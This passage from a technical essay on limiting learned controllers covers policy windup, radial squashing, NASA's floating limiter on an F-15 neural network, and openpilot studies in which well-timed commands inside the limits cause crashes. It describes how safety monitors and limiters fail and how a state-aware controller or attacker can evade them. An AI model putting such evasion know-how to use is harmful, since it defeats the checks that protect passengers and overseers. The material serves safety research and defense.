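Williams and colleagues tested this on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible during re-entry. The policy reached a latitude of 29.96 degrees when trained with the penalty and 24.72 without it. A conventional optimisation program reached 32.19 but needed about 30 seconds to compute the path. Across 1,000 varied starting conditions, the policy trained with the penalty always met the requirements for the end of the flight, while the one trained without it missed them seven times. In several parts of the flight, the mean action of the policy without the penalty drifted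 past the limit during training and never returned. Both were trained using PPO with its usual clip of 0.2, which did not prevent the drift.

Like back-calculation, the penalty corrects for excessive commands. It changes the weights over many rounds of training, whereas back-calculation changes a controller's memory within seconds.

A drifted mean also causes problems after training. If the command in some state is 1.6 times the limit, it has to fall by more than a third before the output changes, so the policy reduces the output late, as the tank's controller did. And if somebody later raises the limit, the machine will receive larger outputs than any applied in training.

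### Output layers that stop learning

The output layer U·tanh(z) caps every action, but it does not stop z from growing. Williams and colleagues point out that windup can therefore still occur before this layer. When z falls from 5 to 4, the output only drops from 99.99% to 99.93% of the cap, so a policy with z this large hardly responds to what it observes.

A policy stuck at the limit also hardly learns, because the slope of tanh is nearly zero there. In the learned flight controller of *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, that slope also multiplies the effect of a penalty on abrupt actions, so the penalty that might have moved the policy away from the limit has little effect.

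A penalty on z itself avoids this because its gradient with respect to z isn't multiplied by the slope of the tanh. Designers who use a tanh layer should therefore penalise large values of z as well as undesirable actions, and record how often z is in the flat part of the curve during training. The outputs alone don't reveal the problem, since 99.93% and 99.99% of the cap look the same.

A network that keeps learning while it controls a machine needs further protection. Its program can pause learning when conditions make the data misleading, much as conditional integration pauses the accumulation of error. NASA flew a network with a stop-learning signal.

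### Commanded and applied actions

A policy with memory can use its own past actions to estimate what it can't observe. Suppose the tank's level gauge gives a reading only every ten minutes, and the policy estimates the level in between by adding up its actions. If it records a command of 5 centimetres a minute while the pump delivers 1, after ten minutes it will estimate a rise of 50 centimetres when the level has risen by 10. It may then drain a tank that was on target. To avoid this error, the policy needs a record of the applied actions. If the limiter runs on a separate chip, this requires a signal back from the chip or an exact copy of its calculation.

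The record also matters in training. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring, and use it to improve the policy. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared two ways of training behind a rate limiter that clips each joint's movement. In the first, the critic learned from the commanded actions, without information about the clipping. In the second, training took the clipping into account and penalised commands outside the limits. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the first method scored 1,798 on average and the second 3,796. The penalty may account for part of the difference.

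A rate limiter's last output is part of the state, so even a policy that doesn't have to estimate anything needs it as an input. Reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. This assumption fails if the last output is missing from the state. In the runaway plant from the section on recovery, the last output can determine whether the plant can still recover, but a policy that observes only x must issue the same command in both cases. A critic that observes only x must likewise assign the same value to a plant that can recover and one that cannot.

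Liao and colleagues prove that adding the previous action to the state restores the Markov property. If the actuator's acceleration is also limited, the state must include the last two outputs, because both are needed to determine how fast the actuator is already moving. A policy without this information can sometimes infer it from the plant's motion, but only after the motion has begun to change.

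### Policies that switch rapidly

Learned policies often run at their output limits. If the reward depends only on the error, the best way to fill the tank is to pump at full speed until the level reaches the target. Close to the target, the best response to even a small error is then a strong action, so a policy that acts in discrete steps can alternate between the two limits, which a clamp allows. For the lightly damped mast described earlier, switching between the limits at the right moments is the most harmful input.

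*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization* cites three examples of learned controllers that switched frequently when the error was close to zero. One was learning while it flew a simulated F-16 fighter, and the other two, for a quadrotor and for spacecraft docking, were trained beforehand. In more recent experiments by Liao and colleagues on HalfCheetah, the policy whose critic did not account for the clipping used on average 77% of the movement its rate limits allowed at each step. Their method used 63% and scored more than twice as much, which means that much of the first policy's movement was useless.

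### Clamp, penalise or build in

A developer can apply limits to a learned policy at different stages.

| Method | Do the limits hold at every step? | Does the policy learn to work within them? |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp or rate limiter added after training | Yes | No |
| Penalty on changes during training | No | Partly |
| Limits built into the output layer | Yes, while that layer is in place | Yes |

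Adding a limiter after training is the simplest method and works with any policy. But rate limiting causes delays, so the policy then controls a different plant from the one it trained on. Smoothing the outputs after training carries a similar risk. The flight-control paper cites the quadrotor study for the finding that filtering a trained policy's outputs can cause oscillations that don't die out.

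The flight-control paper itself uses a penalty on changes in the policy's action. At each step, a model updated during flight predicts the aircraft's next state, and the penalty grows with the difference between the present action and the one the policy would take in that state. Designers usually have to find the weight of such a penalty by trial and error, but here the program raises the weight when the changes exceed a threshold and lowers it when they stay below. The threshold can come directly from the actuator's rate limit. In simulation, the method gave smoother control and better tracking than the same controller without the penalty.

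A penalty only makes large changes less likely, so a machine that can't tolerate them still needs a limiter. The two work well together, because the limiter's side effects are rare when the policy rarely reaches it.

If the limits are part of the output layer, they apply throughout training and the policy's output cannot exceed them. They protect only as long as that layer stays in place and works correctly, which is a reason to keep an independent limiter with the same settings after it. In normal operation, the second limiter never changes the output.

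### Radial squashing

Building a rate limit into the output layer is harder than building in a cap, because the permitted range changes with every action. A robot also has many joints with different limits. On the Unitree H1 humanoid, the hips can move 2.2 times as far per control step as the ankles.

An earlier method, spherical radial squashing, confines the combined movement of all joints to a ball. The ball's radius cannot exceed the limit of the slowest joint, so the fast joints lose much of their range. With a hip limit of 0.40 and an ankle limit of 0.18, the permitted movements form a rectangle, and a circle of radius 0.18 covers 35% of it. For the H1's ten joints, the formula that Liao and colleagues derive gives a ball that contains about one part in 93,000 of the permitted movements.

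Their own method treats each joint separately. Let a_prev be a joint's previous action, δ its rate limit, and a_min and a_max the ends of its range. At each step:

1. The network receives the state and the previous action, and outputs an unbounded number u for the joint.
2. The program works out how far the joint may move in the direction of u. For positive u, this is R = min(δ, a_max − a_prev). For negative u, it is R = min(δ, a_prev − a_min).
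3. The new action is a = a_prev + R·u/√(1 + u²).

Suppose a joint's range is −1 to 1, its rate limit is 0.2, and its last action was 0.9. If u = 3, the joint can move up by at most 0.1 before it reaches the end of its range. It moves by a fraction u/√(1 + u²) = 0.95 of that distance, to 0.995. If u = −3, it can move down by the full 0.2, and it moves by the same fraction of that distance, to 0.71.

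This method respects both limits for every observation and every setting of the weights. The fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the joint moves by no more than R. Since R is at most δ, the rate limit holds, and since R is at most the remaining range, the magnitude limit holds. The method can produce every permitted action except those exactly on the boundary.

Radial squashing flattens out for large u, as tanh does, but more slowly. At u = 5, its slope is about 40 times that of tanh. A penalty on u² during training keeps u out of the flat part. Liao and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over a tanh version to this slower flattening, but this explanation is incomplete. If f is the fraction of R that the joint uses, the slope is (1 − f²)^(3/2) for radial squashing and 1 − f² for tanh, so tanh has the steeper slope for the same movement. Radial squashing helps only when u has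 grown larger than the movement requires.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on four standard simulated robots with two training algorithms, and it had the highest average score in all eight combinations. They then trained a simulated H1 on rough ground and a simulated G1, another Unitree humanoid, on flat ground, with rate limits based on the manufacturer's specifications. The table shows some of the results, including those for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

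| How the limits apply | Ant, score | H1 on rough ground, falls | G1 on flat ground, falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball for all joints | 1,448 | 100% | 91% |
| Clipping, unknown to the critic | 1,517 | 88.0% | 0.0% |
| Clipping, taken into account in training | 1,998 | 70.2% | 5.7% |
| Separate limits with tanh | 2,719 | 58.7% | 2.2% |
| Separate limits with radial squashing | 3,112 | 48.7% | 0.3% |

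Most of the improvement over the ball comes from treating the joints separately, which the tanh version also does. The difference between the last two rows is less certain. On the Ant, the standard deviation for radial squashing was 788, twice its lead over tanh. On HalfCheetah with the same algorithm, the lead was only 2%.

The limits themselves also reduced performance. With radial squashing, the Ant scored 4,199 when each joint could change by up to 1.0 per step, and 3,112 when the limits were 0.2 for some joints and 0.5 for the others.

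The method guarantees that commands comply with the limits, but not that the robot stays in safe states. In the humanoid tests, all five methods complied at every step, yet the H1 fell in nearly half of its test episodes even with the best of them. The proof covers only the arithmetic of the output layer and includes no model of the robot or the ground. On flat ground, the G1 had a fall rate of 0.3% under the same guarantee, and a slightly lower one with plain clipping.

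The single ball allowed the smallest movements and led to the most falls on both robots. It restricted the hips to 45% of the movement their rate limits allowed, and a robot that is starting to topple needs fast hip movements to catch itself.

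## A neural network flown under output limits

An output layer can enforce limits only while the computer that runs it works properly. NASA had to plan for a faulty computer when it added a neural network to the controls of an F-15 fighter. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help pilots control damaged aircraft. According to a NASA fact sheet, test flights in 1999 used a network trained in advance. In 2006 the project flew a network that kept learning in the air, and an improved version followed.

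### A correction from a single computer

The test aircraft was a heavily modified NF-15B. It had canards, which are small movable wings ahead of the main ones, and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. Its flight control system had four parallel channels, so it could keep working after a fault in one of them. The network ran on a separate, faster processor with no backup. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that using one processor kept the system simpler but added risk.

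The flight computer turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired rotation, then used a simplified model of the aircraft to work out how far to move each surface. A conventional feedback controller corrected the remaining error. The network added a further correction in each of three axes: pitch (nose up or down), roll, and yaw (nose left or right). It was tiny by today's standards. In pitch, the correction was a sum of seven inputs, such as the pitch error and the angle of the oncoming air, each multiplied by a weight:

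u = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₇b₇.

The network updated its weights 80 times a second with the rule

dwᵢ/dt = −G·(Z·bᵢ + L·|Z|·wᵢ),

where Z is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L pulls each weight back towards zero. The weights had caps of their own, and the network ignored small errors. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, cite a proof that the weights and the tracking error stay bounded. But the proof assumes that the processor follows the learning rule, which a broken one may not.

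NASA tested the network by simulating damage in software. One kind of simulated failure froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Another changed how the canards responded to the oncoming air, which made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the network improved the pitch loop's phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees under the most severe canard failure that NASA had flown with the network on.

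The engineers mainly feared a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands a large deflection and holds it, which could overload the airframe and the pilot. The project's pilots required that switching off the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight. NASA also wanted to keep structural loads below 80% of the design limit.

### A monitor that tripped too late

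The first safety monitor disengaged the network and returned control to the conventional system if the aircraft's speed, altitude, rotation, acceleration or any of several other state variables left its permitted range.

In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, this monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. By the time-to-harm test, the monitor detected the failure too late to allow recovery. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its threshold. Larson and colleagues judged this response unacceptable too. One of the monitor's two settings allowed 1 g sideways, twice the pilots' limit.

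A lower threshold would not have solved the problem in pitch. The pilots' requirement meant a peak of at most 3 g in level flight, where the normal reading is 1 g, so the threshold would have had to be below 3 g to leave room for the overshoot. The monitor would then have disengaged the network in every 4 g turn in the test programme.

Limiting the network's command directly was also difficult, because a damaged aircraft can need large, lasting corrections. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that when the software froze the left stabilator 4 degrees from its normal position, the right one had to move 3 degrees and each aileron more than 5.5 degrees just to keep the aircraft in balance. A tight clamp would have prevented these corrections. The network also had to make small corrections quickly, and a strict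 rate limit would have delayed them.

### The floating limiter

NASA's solution was the floating limiter, a window that slowly follows the network's command. In simplified form, let v be the command, c the centre of the window, D the distance from the centre to each edge, and R the fastest rate at which the window may drift. At each step, the centre moves towards v by at most R·Δt, and the limiter passes on

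u = min(max(v, c − D), c + D).

Inside the window, the command can change at any rate. If it keeps moving in one direction faster than R, it reaches the edge, and from then on the output can move only as fast as the window. The flight computer then starts a timer and signals the network to stop learning, to guard against windup in the network's weights.

If the command moves back inside the window in time, the timer resets. Otherwise, the flight computer disengages the network. It also does so immediately if the command leaves a fixed outer range. This range is necessary because the window follows a slowly changing command, which "could grow indefinitely" without a fixed boundary (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004, *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*).

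With the published settings, the limiter passes only a small part of a hardover. The network's command was a correction to the aircraft's angular acceleration, measured in deg/s². In pitch, D was 52 deg/s², the outer range was 300 deg/s² and the timer ran for 0.10 seconds. Suppose the window may drift at 60 deg/s³ and the command jumps to just inside the outer range. The limiter passes 52 deg/s² at once and another 6 deg/s² over the next 0.10 seconds, and then the network is off. The aircraft receives at most 58 deg/s², less than a fifth of the outer range.

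The window's drift rate varied during a test. Before a simulated failure, the healthy aircraft needed only small corrections, so the pitch window could drift at just 1 deg/s³. When the software inserted the failure, the limiter switched to a faster rate for a three-second transition and then to a final rate. Larson and colleagues tuned these rates in a simulator until hardovers stayed within the limits on acceleration and structural load.

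### Simulated hardovers

All the hardovers in the published results were simulated. In the two main examples, the aircraft was in level flight with a simulated failure when the hardover began.

| Simulated failure before the hardover | Limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Peak load on the forward fuselage, as a share of the design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canards destabilise the aircraft | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
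| Canards destabilise the aircraft | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Left stabilator frozen | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left stabilator frozen | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

The floating limiter also reduced the peak in the earlier pitch example from about 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. It acted on the command before the aircraft responded, whereas the state monitor could act only after the acceleration had built up.

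The engineers also simulated hardovers during rolls, 4 g turns and rapid reversals of a banked turn. They inserted one hardover per run and moved its start by half a second each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80% of the design load, they did not fly that test condition unless further analysis suggested that the pre-programmed stick movements had contributed to the excess load. In that case they repeated the simulation with movements recorded from a pilot, and flew the condition if the loads stayed within the 80% limit.

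This tests one kind of fault thoroughly but does not cover every command the limiter permits. The second round also relied on the pilot to keep the loads down.

The flights did not directly test the protection. Bosworth reports in the slides *F-15 IFCS* that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive stick movements. The evidence that the limiter would have contained a real hardover therefore comes from the simulator. Larson and colleagues found that the simulator closely matched the aircraft's motion in a flight with a frozen stabilator. It was less accurate for the canard failures, which destabilised the real aircraft less than predicted.

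### What the limiter lets through

The network can reach the outer range without touching the edge of the window. The fastest way is for its output to jump almost to the edge and then drift just slower than the window moves. In pitch, the jump covers nearly 52 of the 300 deg/s², which leaves 248 to cover at the permitted drift rate.

| Pitch setting | Permitted drift, deg/s³ | Shortest time to the outer range |
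|---|---|---|
| Before a failure | 1 | 4 min 8 s |
| Canard failure, wider of two settings | 20 | 12 s |
| Stabilator frozen 2 or 4 degrees from its normal position | 60 | 4.1 s |
| Stabilator frozen at its normal position, after the transition | 90 | 2.8 s |

Without the initial jump, a command that starts at zero takes five minutes to leave the outer range at the slowest setting and five seconds at 60 deg/s³. In both cases, neither the timer nor the stop-learning signal comes on before the command leaves that range. If the command stops just inside the edge of the range, it can stay there indefinitely.

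This was partly intentional. Bomben and colleagues explain that the moving window lets the network make large, slow adjustments to rebalance an asymmetric aircraft. The conventional controller could counteract part of an unwanted drift. The state monitor was also still active, and it should work better against a drift than against a hardover because the acceleration builds up more gradually. But the published simulations covered only hardovers, so they do not show how high the acceleration would go if the command drifted to its outer range in four seconds.

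The roll settings were much looser. With a stabilator frozen 4 degrees from its normal position, the window could eventually drift at up to 850 deg/s³, so a command could cross from the edge of the window to the outer range in 0.7 seconds. A roll hardover could reach about 410 deg/s², more than half of the outer range, before the quarter-second timer ran out. The limiter's protection varied greatly between axes and failures.

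Larson and colleagues found that four of the improved network's yaw weights kept growing throughout a simulator test, even though the aircraft was undamaged. The yaw correction grew with them. The weights stayed well below 1, and switching off the network disturbed the aircraft only slightly. The test card lists this growth alongside good handling and an otherwise successful result.

### Nuisance disengagements

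Tight limits also interrupted legitimate corrections. In a few simulations, the limiter disengaged the network within a few time steps of it being switched on, or partway through a manoeuvre. This happened mostly with the largest stabilator and canard failures, where the network had the most to correct. Larson and colleagues describe the limiter as "too efficient" in these cases. They avoided the problem by replacing the programmed stick movements with recordings of a pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's poorer handling.

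In flight, Bomben and colleagues found no nuisance disengagements during normal flying and a few during aggressive flying. Pilots could use the network's full range as long as they did not pull the stick back faster than the window could drift. This still allowed manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns. A test pilot can follow such a rule, but a pilot avoiding a collision may have to break it and could then lose the network's help when the aircraft is hardest to control.

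### Oscillations within the limits

The 2006 network also caused trouble without any computer fault. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) describes tests in which pilots flew in formation with one stabilator frozen. The network generally improved the pitch response, but one pilot experienced pilot-induced oscillations in roll. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, this pilot rated precise flying at 4 without the network, but gave roll a 7 with it.

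Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. A different weight could have offset the effect, but it hardly changed during the task. It adjusted only when roll errors exceeded a threshold, and the errors stayed below it even during the oscillation.

The design also tended to raise the network's gain. One of the network's inputs was the output of the conventional feedback controller, which depended on the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the input's weight tended to grow in only one direction. Commands also took four or five time steps, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, to travel between the network and the flight computer. Burken and colleagues explain that these delays caused tracking errors, which increased the weight. The higher gain could cause oscillations, which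 produced more errors for the network to learn from.

The canard tests showed a similar tendency. A pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency, then repeated the exercise without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its cap. According to Bosworth, the loop's gain rose, which reduced its stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have caused the structure to vibrate.

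The floating limiter is poorly suited to catching this because it checks the size and movement of the correction, and a network with a dangerously high gain still produces only a small correction while the error is small. An earlier version of Napolitano and colleagues' safety monitor also checked the network's weights and how fast they changed, but they dropped those checks to make the monitor simpler and easier to validate. In one of their simulated failures, the check on the sum of the weights had detected a problem that the output check missed, and in another the reverse happened.

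NASA fixed the oscillation by redesigning the network. The new version no longer used the feedback controller's output as an input, learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres and let its weights decay. For precise formation flying with a frozen stabilator, the average pilot rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues caution that they had few ratings, but roll and pitch tracking errors also fell.

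### What the protection depended on

The limiter did well in the simulations because the engineers knew which fault they were guarding against. A hardover is fast and keeps pushing in one direction, while most useful corrections are either small or slow, so the limiter could distinguish them without information about the purpose of the network's commands. It would be much less effective against a fault that resembled a normal correction.

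The engineers also had a model from an earlier programme that predicted structural loads at 20 points on the airframe, and they checked it against sensors in flight. They kept the flights subsonic and between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. Measured loads mostly stayed below 70% of the design limit, although a few on the ailerons reached 84%.

Bomben and colleagues first tried to run the loads model onboard to check directly whether a manoeuvre would overstress the aircraft. The model needed more memory than the flight computer had, and they later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough. The team therefore used it to choose safe tests in advance and to monitor flights from the ground. The aileron actuators were too weak to break the structure, which provided some protection. The stabilators had no such protection and could be damaged if pushed to their limit.

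The design resembles the capped correction to a trusted controller, for which a worst-case bound is possible, but NASA relied on simulated faults to set the limits. It also relied on the conventional controller, which ran on redundant computers and could take over at any time, removing the correction altogether. In the scheme of Napolitano and colleagues, switching back also ended the simulated failure, so the conventional controller took over a healthy aircraft. Even so, the team avoided larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to the conventional system would have disturbed the aircraft too much. With real damage, the conventional controller would have to control an aircraft with the same failure that the network had been correcting.

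The limiter's settings also depended on information that would be missing after real damage. NASA chose drift rates for each type and size of failure, which it knew because its own software had inserted the failures. The network was supposed to adapt without that information. On an aircraft with unknown damage, engineers would need either a reliable way to identify the failure or a single setting for all failures. A single setting loose enough for the worst damage would let more of a hardover through in every other case, and a tighter one would switch off the network under the worst damage, when the aircraft most needed it.

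## Harm from well-timed commands within the limits

NASA's floating limiter could catch a hardover because hardovers differ from normal corrections in size and speed, but many dangerous commands are within the normal range of both. An ordinary acceleration or a slight turn of the wheel can cause a crash if it comes at the wrong moment, and a limiter that checks only size and rate of change cannot detect bad timing.

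### The same command in two situations

Suppose a driver-assistance system is limited to accelerating a car at 2 m/s² and braking it at 3.5 m/s². The car is 100 metres behind another and travelling at the same speed when a fault makes it accelerate at the full 2 m/s². The gap shrinks by less than half a metre in the first 0.65 seconds and closes completely after ten seconds.

Now suppose the car is 30 metres behind and closing at 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour). It needs 17.9 metres to avoid a collision by braking at 3.5 m/s². After 0.65 seconds of the same faulty acceleration, the gap has shrunk to 22.3 metres, and the car now needs all of it to brake. If the fault lasts any longer, no permitted braking can prevent the collision, so the car has left its recoverable region even though every command was within the limits.

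A command can also be wrong because it comes late. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models at steering a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at up to 3.5 metres per second. Openpilot's limits clamped the steering. Only one of 11 attempts reached the finish, and a safety driver braked in the other ten. One common error was to act on an old image. The car kept moving while the model processed the image, so the command suited a place the car had already left.

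### How information brings the worst case closer

A proof over all permitted outputs gives the worst harm that any controller could cause, but not how close a particular controller will come to it. Let H(x, u) be the harm that results when the plant is in state x and the controller sends the output sequence u. Then

max_u E[H(x, u)] ≤ E[max_u H(x, u)] ≤ H_max,

where E is an average over the states that the plant may be in. The left side is the most harm that a sequence chosen in advance can cause on average, and random sequences can't exceed it. The middle is what a controller can cause if it observes the state before it chooses. H_max is the bound from the proof.

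If a command does harm only when it begins in a particular five seconds of a 50-second drive, starting it at a random time causes harm one time in ten. Under the same limits and the same proof, a controller that can recognise those five seconds can cause harm every time.

This argument applies when the harm serves the controller's goal, for example because an attacker has taken it over or its reward favours something dangerous. A controller that aims to drive safely can use the same information to avoid accidents. In *DrivingBench*, GPT-6 Astra was the only model to finish the course, while two models with the same limits never got past the first corner. A more capable controller can therefore bring about both better and worse outcomes within the same limits.

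### Timed commands in openpilot

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) compared random and well-timed commands in openpilot. The researchers ran openpilot in the CARLA driving simulator and replaced some of the software's commands with faulty ones of permitted size. In each 50-second run, the car approached a slower car at 60 miles per hour from 50, 70 or 100 metres away. The car ahead drove at a steady 35 or 50 miles per hour, slowed down, or sped up.

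The faulty commands accelerated, braked, steered left, steered right, or combined steering with acceleration or braking. A simulated driver took control 2.5 seconds after noticing a warning or an anomaly. Zhou and colleagues counted a hazard when the car followed too closely, stopped with no car ahead, or left its lane. They ran 14,400 simulations for the strategy with random start times and durations, and 1,440 for each of the other strategies.

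The looser limits in the table allowed 2.4 m/s² of acceleration, 4 m/s² of braking and 0.5 degrees of steering. The tighter ones allowed 2 m/s², 3.5 m/s² and 0.25 degrees, and also kept the car's predicted speed within 110% of its cruising speed.

| Start of the faulty commands | Duration | Limits | Hazards | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | Looser | 39.8% | 22.9% |
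| Random | 2.5 s | Looser | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Timed to the traffic | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 s | Looser | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Timed to the traffic | Timed to the traffic | Looser | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Timed to the traffic | Timed to the traffic | Tighter | 83.4% | 44.5% |

Random commands caused hazards in 39.8% of runs, and fully timed commands caused them in 83.4%, despite the tighter limits. But with short random durations, timed starts produced fewer hazards than random starts and about as many accidents.

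Zhou and colleagues plotted a sample of the acceleration runs, which helps to explain this. In that sample, a hazard occurred only if the command began after about 24 seconds and lasted at least 1.5 seconds. A command with a random start and duration meets both conditions about 22% of the time.

The fully timed commands probably also ran for longer. Under the tighter limits, faulty acceleration took 5.0 seconds on average to produce a hazard, twice the longest random duration. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of choosing when to start and continuing for as long as necessary.

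### What the tighter limits prevented

The last two rows of the table differ only in the limits. Accidents fell from 55.0% to 44.5% under the tighter limits, but results differed greatly between commands. Each figure below is out of 240 runs.

| Faulty command | Accidents, looser limits | Accidents, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 120 | 160 |
| Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Steer left | 175 | 1 |
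| Steer right | 240 | 240 |
| Accelerate and steer | 240 | 240 |
| Brake and steer | 17 | 0 |

The results for steering left are the clearest evidence that tighter limits can help. Accidents fell from 175 to 1, and the limits must be the reason, because the simulated driver prevented no steering hazards under either set of limits. Steering right caused an accident every time. The car had little room on that side because it started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail on a road that curved left.

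Steering commands generally produced a hazard within about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds, before a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time could respond. This is expected, since openpilot's steering limits allow a car to move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, and the timed commands began when the car was already within ten centimetres of the edge of its lane.

Hazards rose from 76.6% to 83.4% under the tighter limits because of the braking commands. Under the looser limits, the driver noticed the hard braking and often intervened. Under the tighter limits, braking, with or without steering, caused 471 hazards in 480 runs but no accidents. Accidents from acceleration similarly rose because the driver no longer reacted to it.

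### A driver who seldom noticed

The simulated driver looked mainly for commands beyond the limits, a speed more than 10% above the cruising speed, and warnings from the system. It rarely acted when commands stayed within the tighter limits, even when the car was about to hit another. A real driver watching the road might have braked. The simulated driver therefore failed to prevent these accidents largely because of how the researchers programmed it.

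Another weakness of the lane results is that the simulated car crossed its lane markings about once every two seconds even in runs without faulty commands, although Zhou and colleagues counted no hazards in those runs. A controller that kept to the middle of its lane would have left more room for error.

The simulation also had no automatic emergency braking. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) added it in a similar simulation, along with a copy of the panda's checks and a more watchful driver. Well-timed acceleration within the limits caused a collision in 81.9% of 1,000 runs without emergency braking and in 20.3% with it.

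Making the driver more watchful made little difference on its own. The more watchful driver reacted to an unsafe following distance, but the example given of such a distance is less than the length of a car. At a closing speed of 11 metres per second, a gap of 4.5 metres closes in 0.4 seconds, and this driver still needed 2.5 seconds to react.

Larger commands were not always more harmful. In another test with emergency braking, the researchers replayed commands that changed the car's motion more gradually. These caused collisions in 34.5% of runs, probably because the brakes came on later.

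### Independent braking and driver action

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested several protections on a newer version of openpilot in a different simulator. They introduced errors into its perception instead of its commands. The errors made openpilot overestimate the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres, miscalculate how sharply to turn, or both. With no protection, every run with an error ended in an accident.

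The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented. The output check blocked accelerations above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s².

| Protection | Distance errors | Steering errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and output check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking that used the faulty distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
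| Driver, output check and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident caused by distance errors, while emergency braking that relied on the faulty distance prevented fewer than one in five. The independent sensor gave the braking system the correct distance to the car ahead, which neither openpilot nor the output check had.

With only one type of error, adding the output check to the driver made little difference, as one would expect if a car that misjudges its surroundings mostly responds with commands of ordinary size. With both types, the driver did much worse with the check than without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that emergency braking can override a driver who is steering to safety, but these runs had no emergency braking, so the cause is unclear.

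Steering errors were harder to contain, and no combination in the table prevented much more than half of the accidents they caused. A driver acting alone prevented 78% with a reaction time of one second, 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. On a simulated icy road, the driver, the check and braking on faulty data together prevented 18%, down from 47% on a dry road.

Independent braking does not always work as well as it did here. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks*, an optimised disturbance to openpilot's camera images caused a collision in 48.7% of runs even when the emergency brakes had their own uncompromised camera. The car's motion changed so gradually that the brakes came on too late. That study used higher speeds and an older version of openpilot. In Chen and colleagues' own baseline, 12 of 120 runs without any introduced error ended in an accident, ten of them after the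 car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

### Random and optimised disturbances of equal size

Experiments in reinforcement learning allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can set the same limit on random and optimised disturbances. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a disturbance δ to every action of a trained policy. The actions ranged from −1 to 1, and no component of δ could exceed ε in magnitude.

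They compared four ways of choosing δ. The first drew it at random from the permitted range, and the second chose randomly between −ε and ε. A "one-step" method used a critic to find the disturbance that would most reduce the expected reward if the policy then continued undisturbed. A "long-horizon" method took later disturbances into account, using a critic that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[min_{|δ| ≤ ε} Q(s′, a′ + δ)].

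R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount slightly below 1, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The table shows the scores of a simulated two-legged walker, which scored 3,953 when undisturbed.

| Size ε | Random | Random, always full size | One-step | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 3,835 | 3,576 | 2,492 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 2,356 | 960 | 359 |
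| 0.4 | 3,465 | 1,508 | 480 | 95 |

Random disturbances of size 0.4 lowered the walker's score by 12%, while long-horizon disturbances of the same size lowered it by 98%. Long-horizon disturbances a quarter as large still lowered the score three times as much as the random ones did. An engineer who chose a limit after testing with random disturbances would greatly underestimate how much harm the limit allows.

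Training can reduce the damage. Nie and colleagues also trained a policy to allow for the worst disturbance of size 0.2. Against long-horizon disturbances of size 0.1, it scored 4,099, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary policy, but its score fell to 351 at size 0.4. Even the long-horizon results may understate the worst case, because the critic only approximates the most harmful disturbance.

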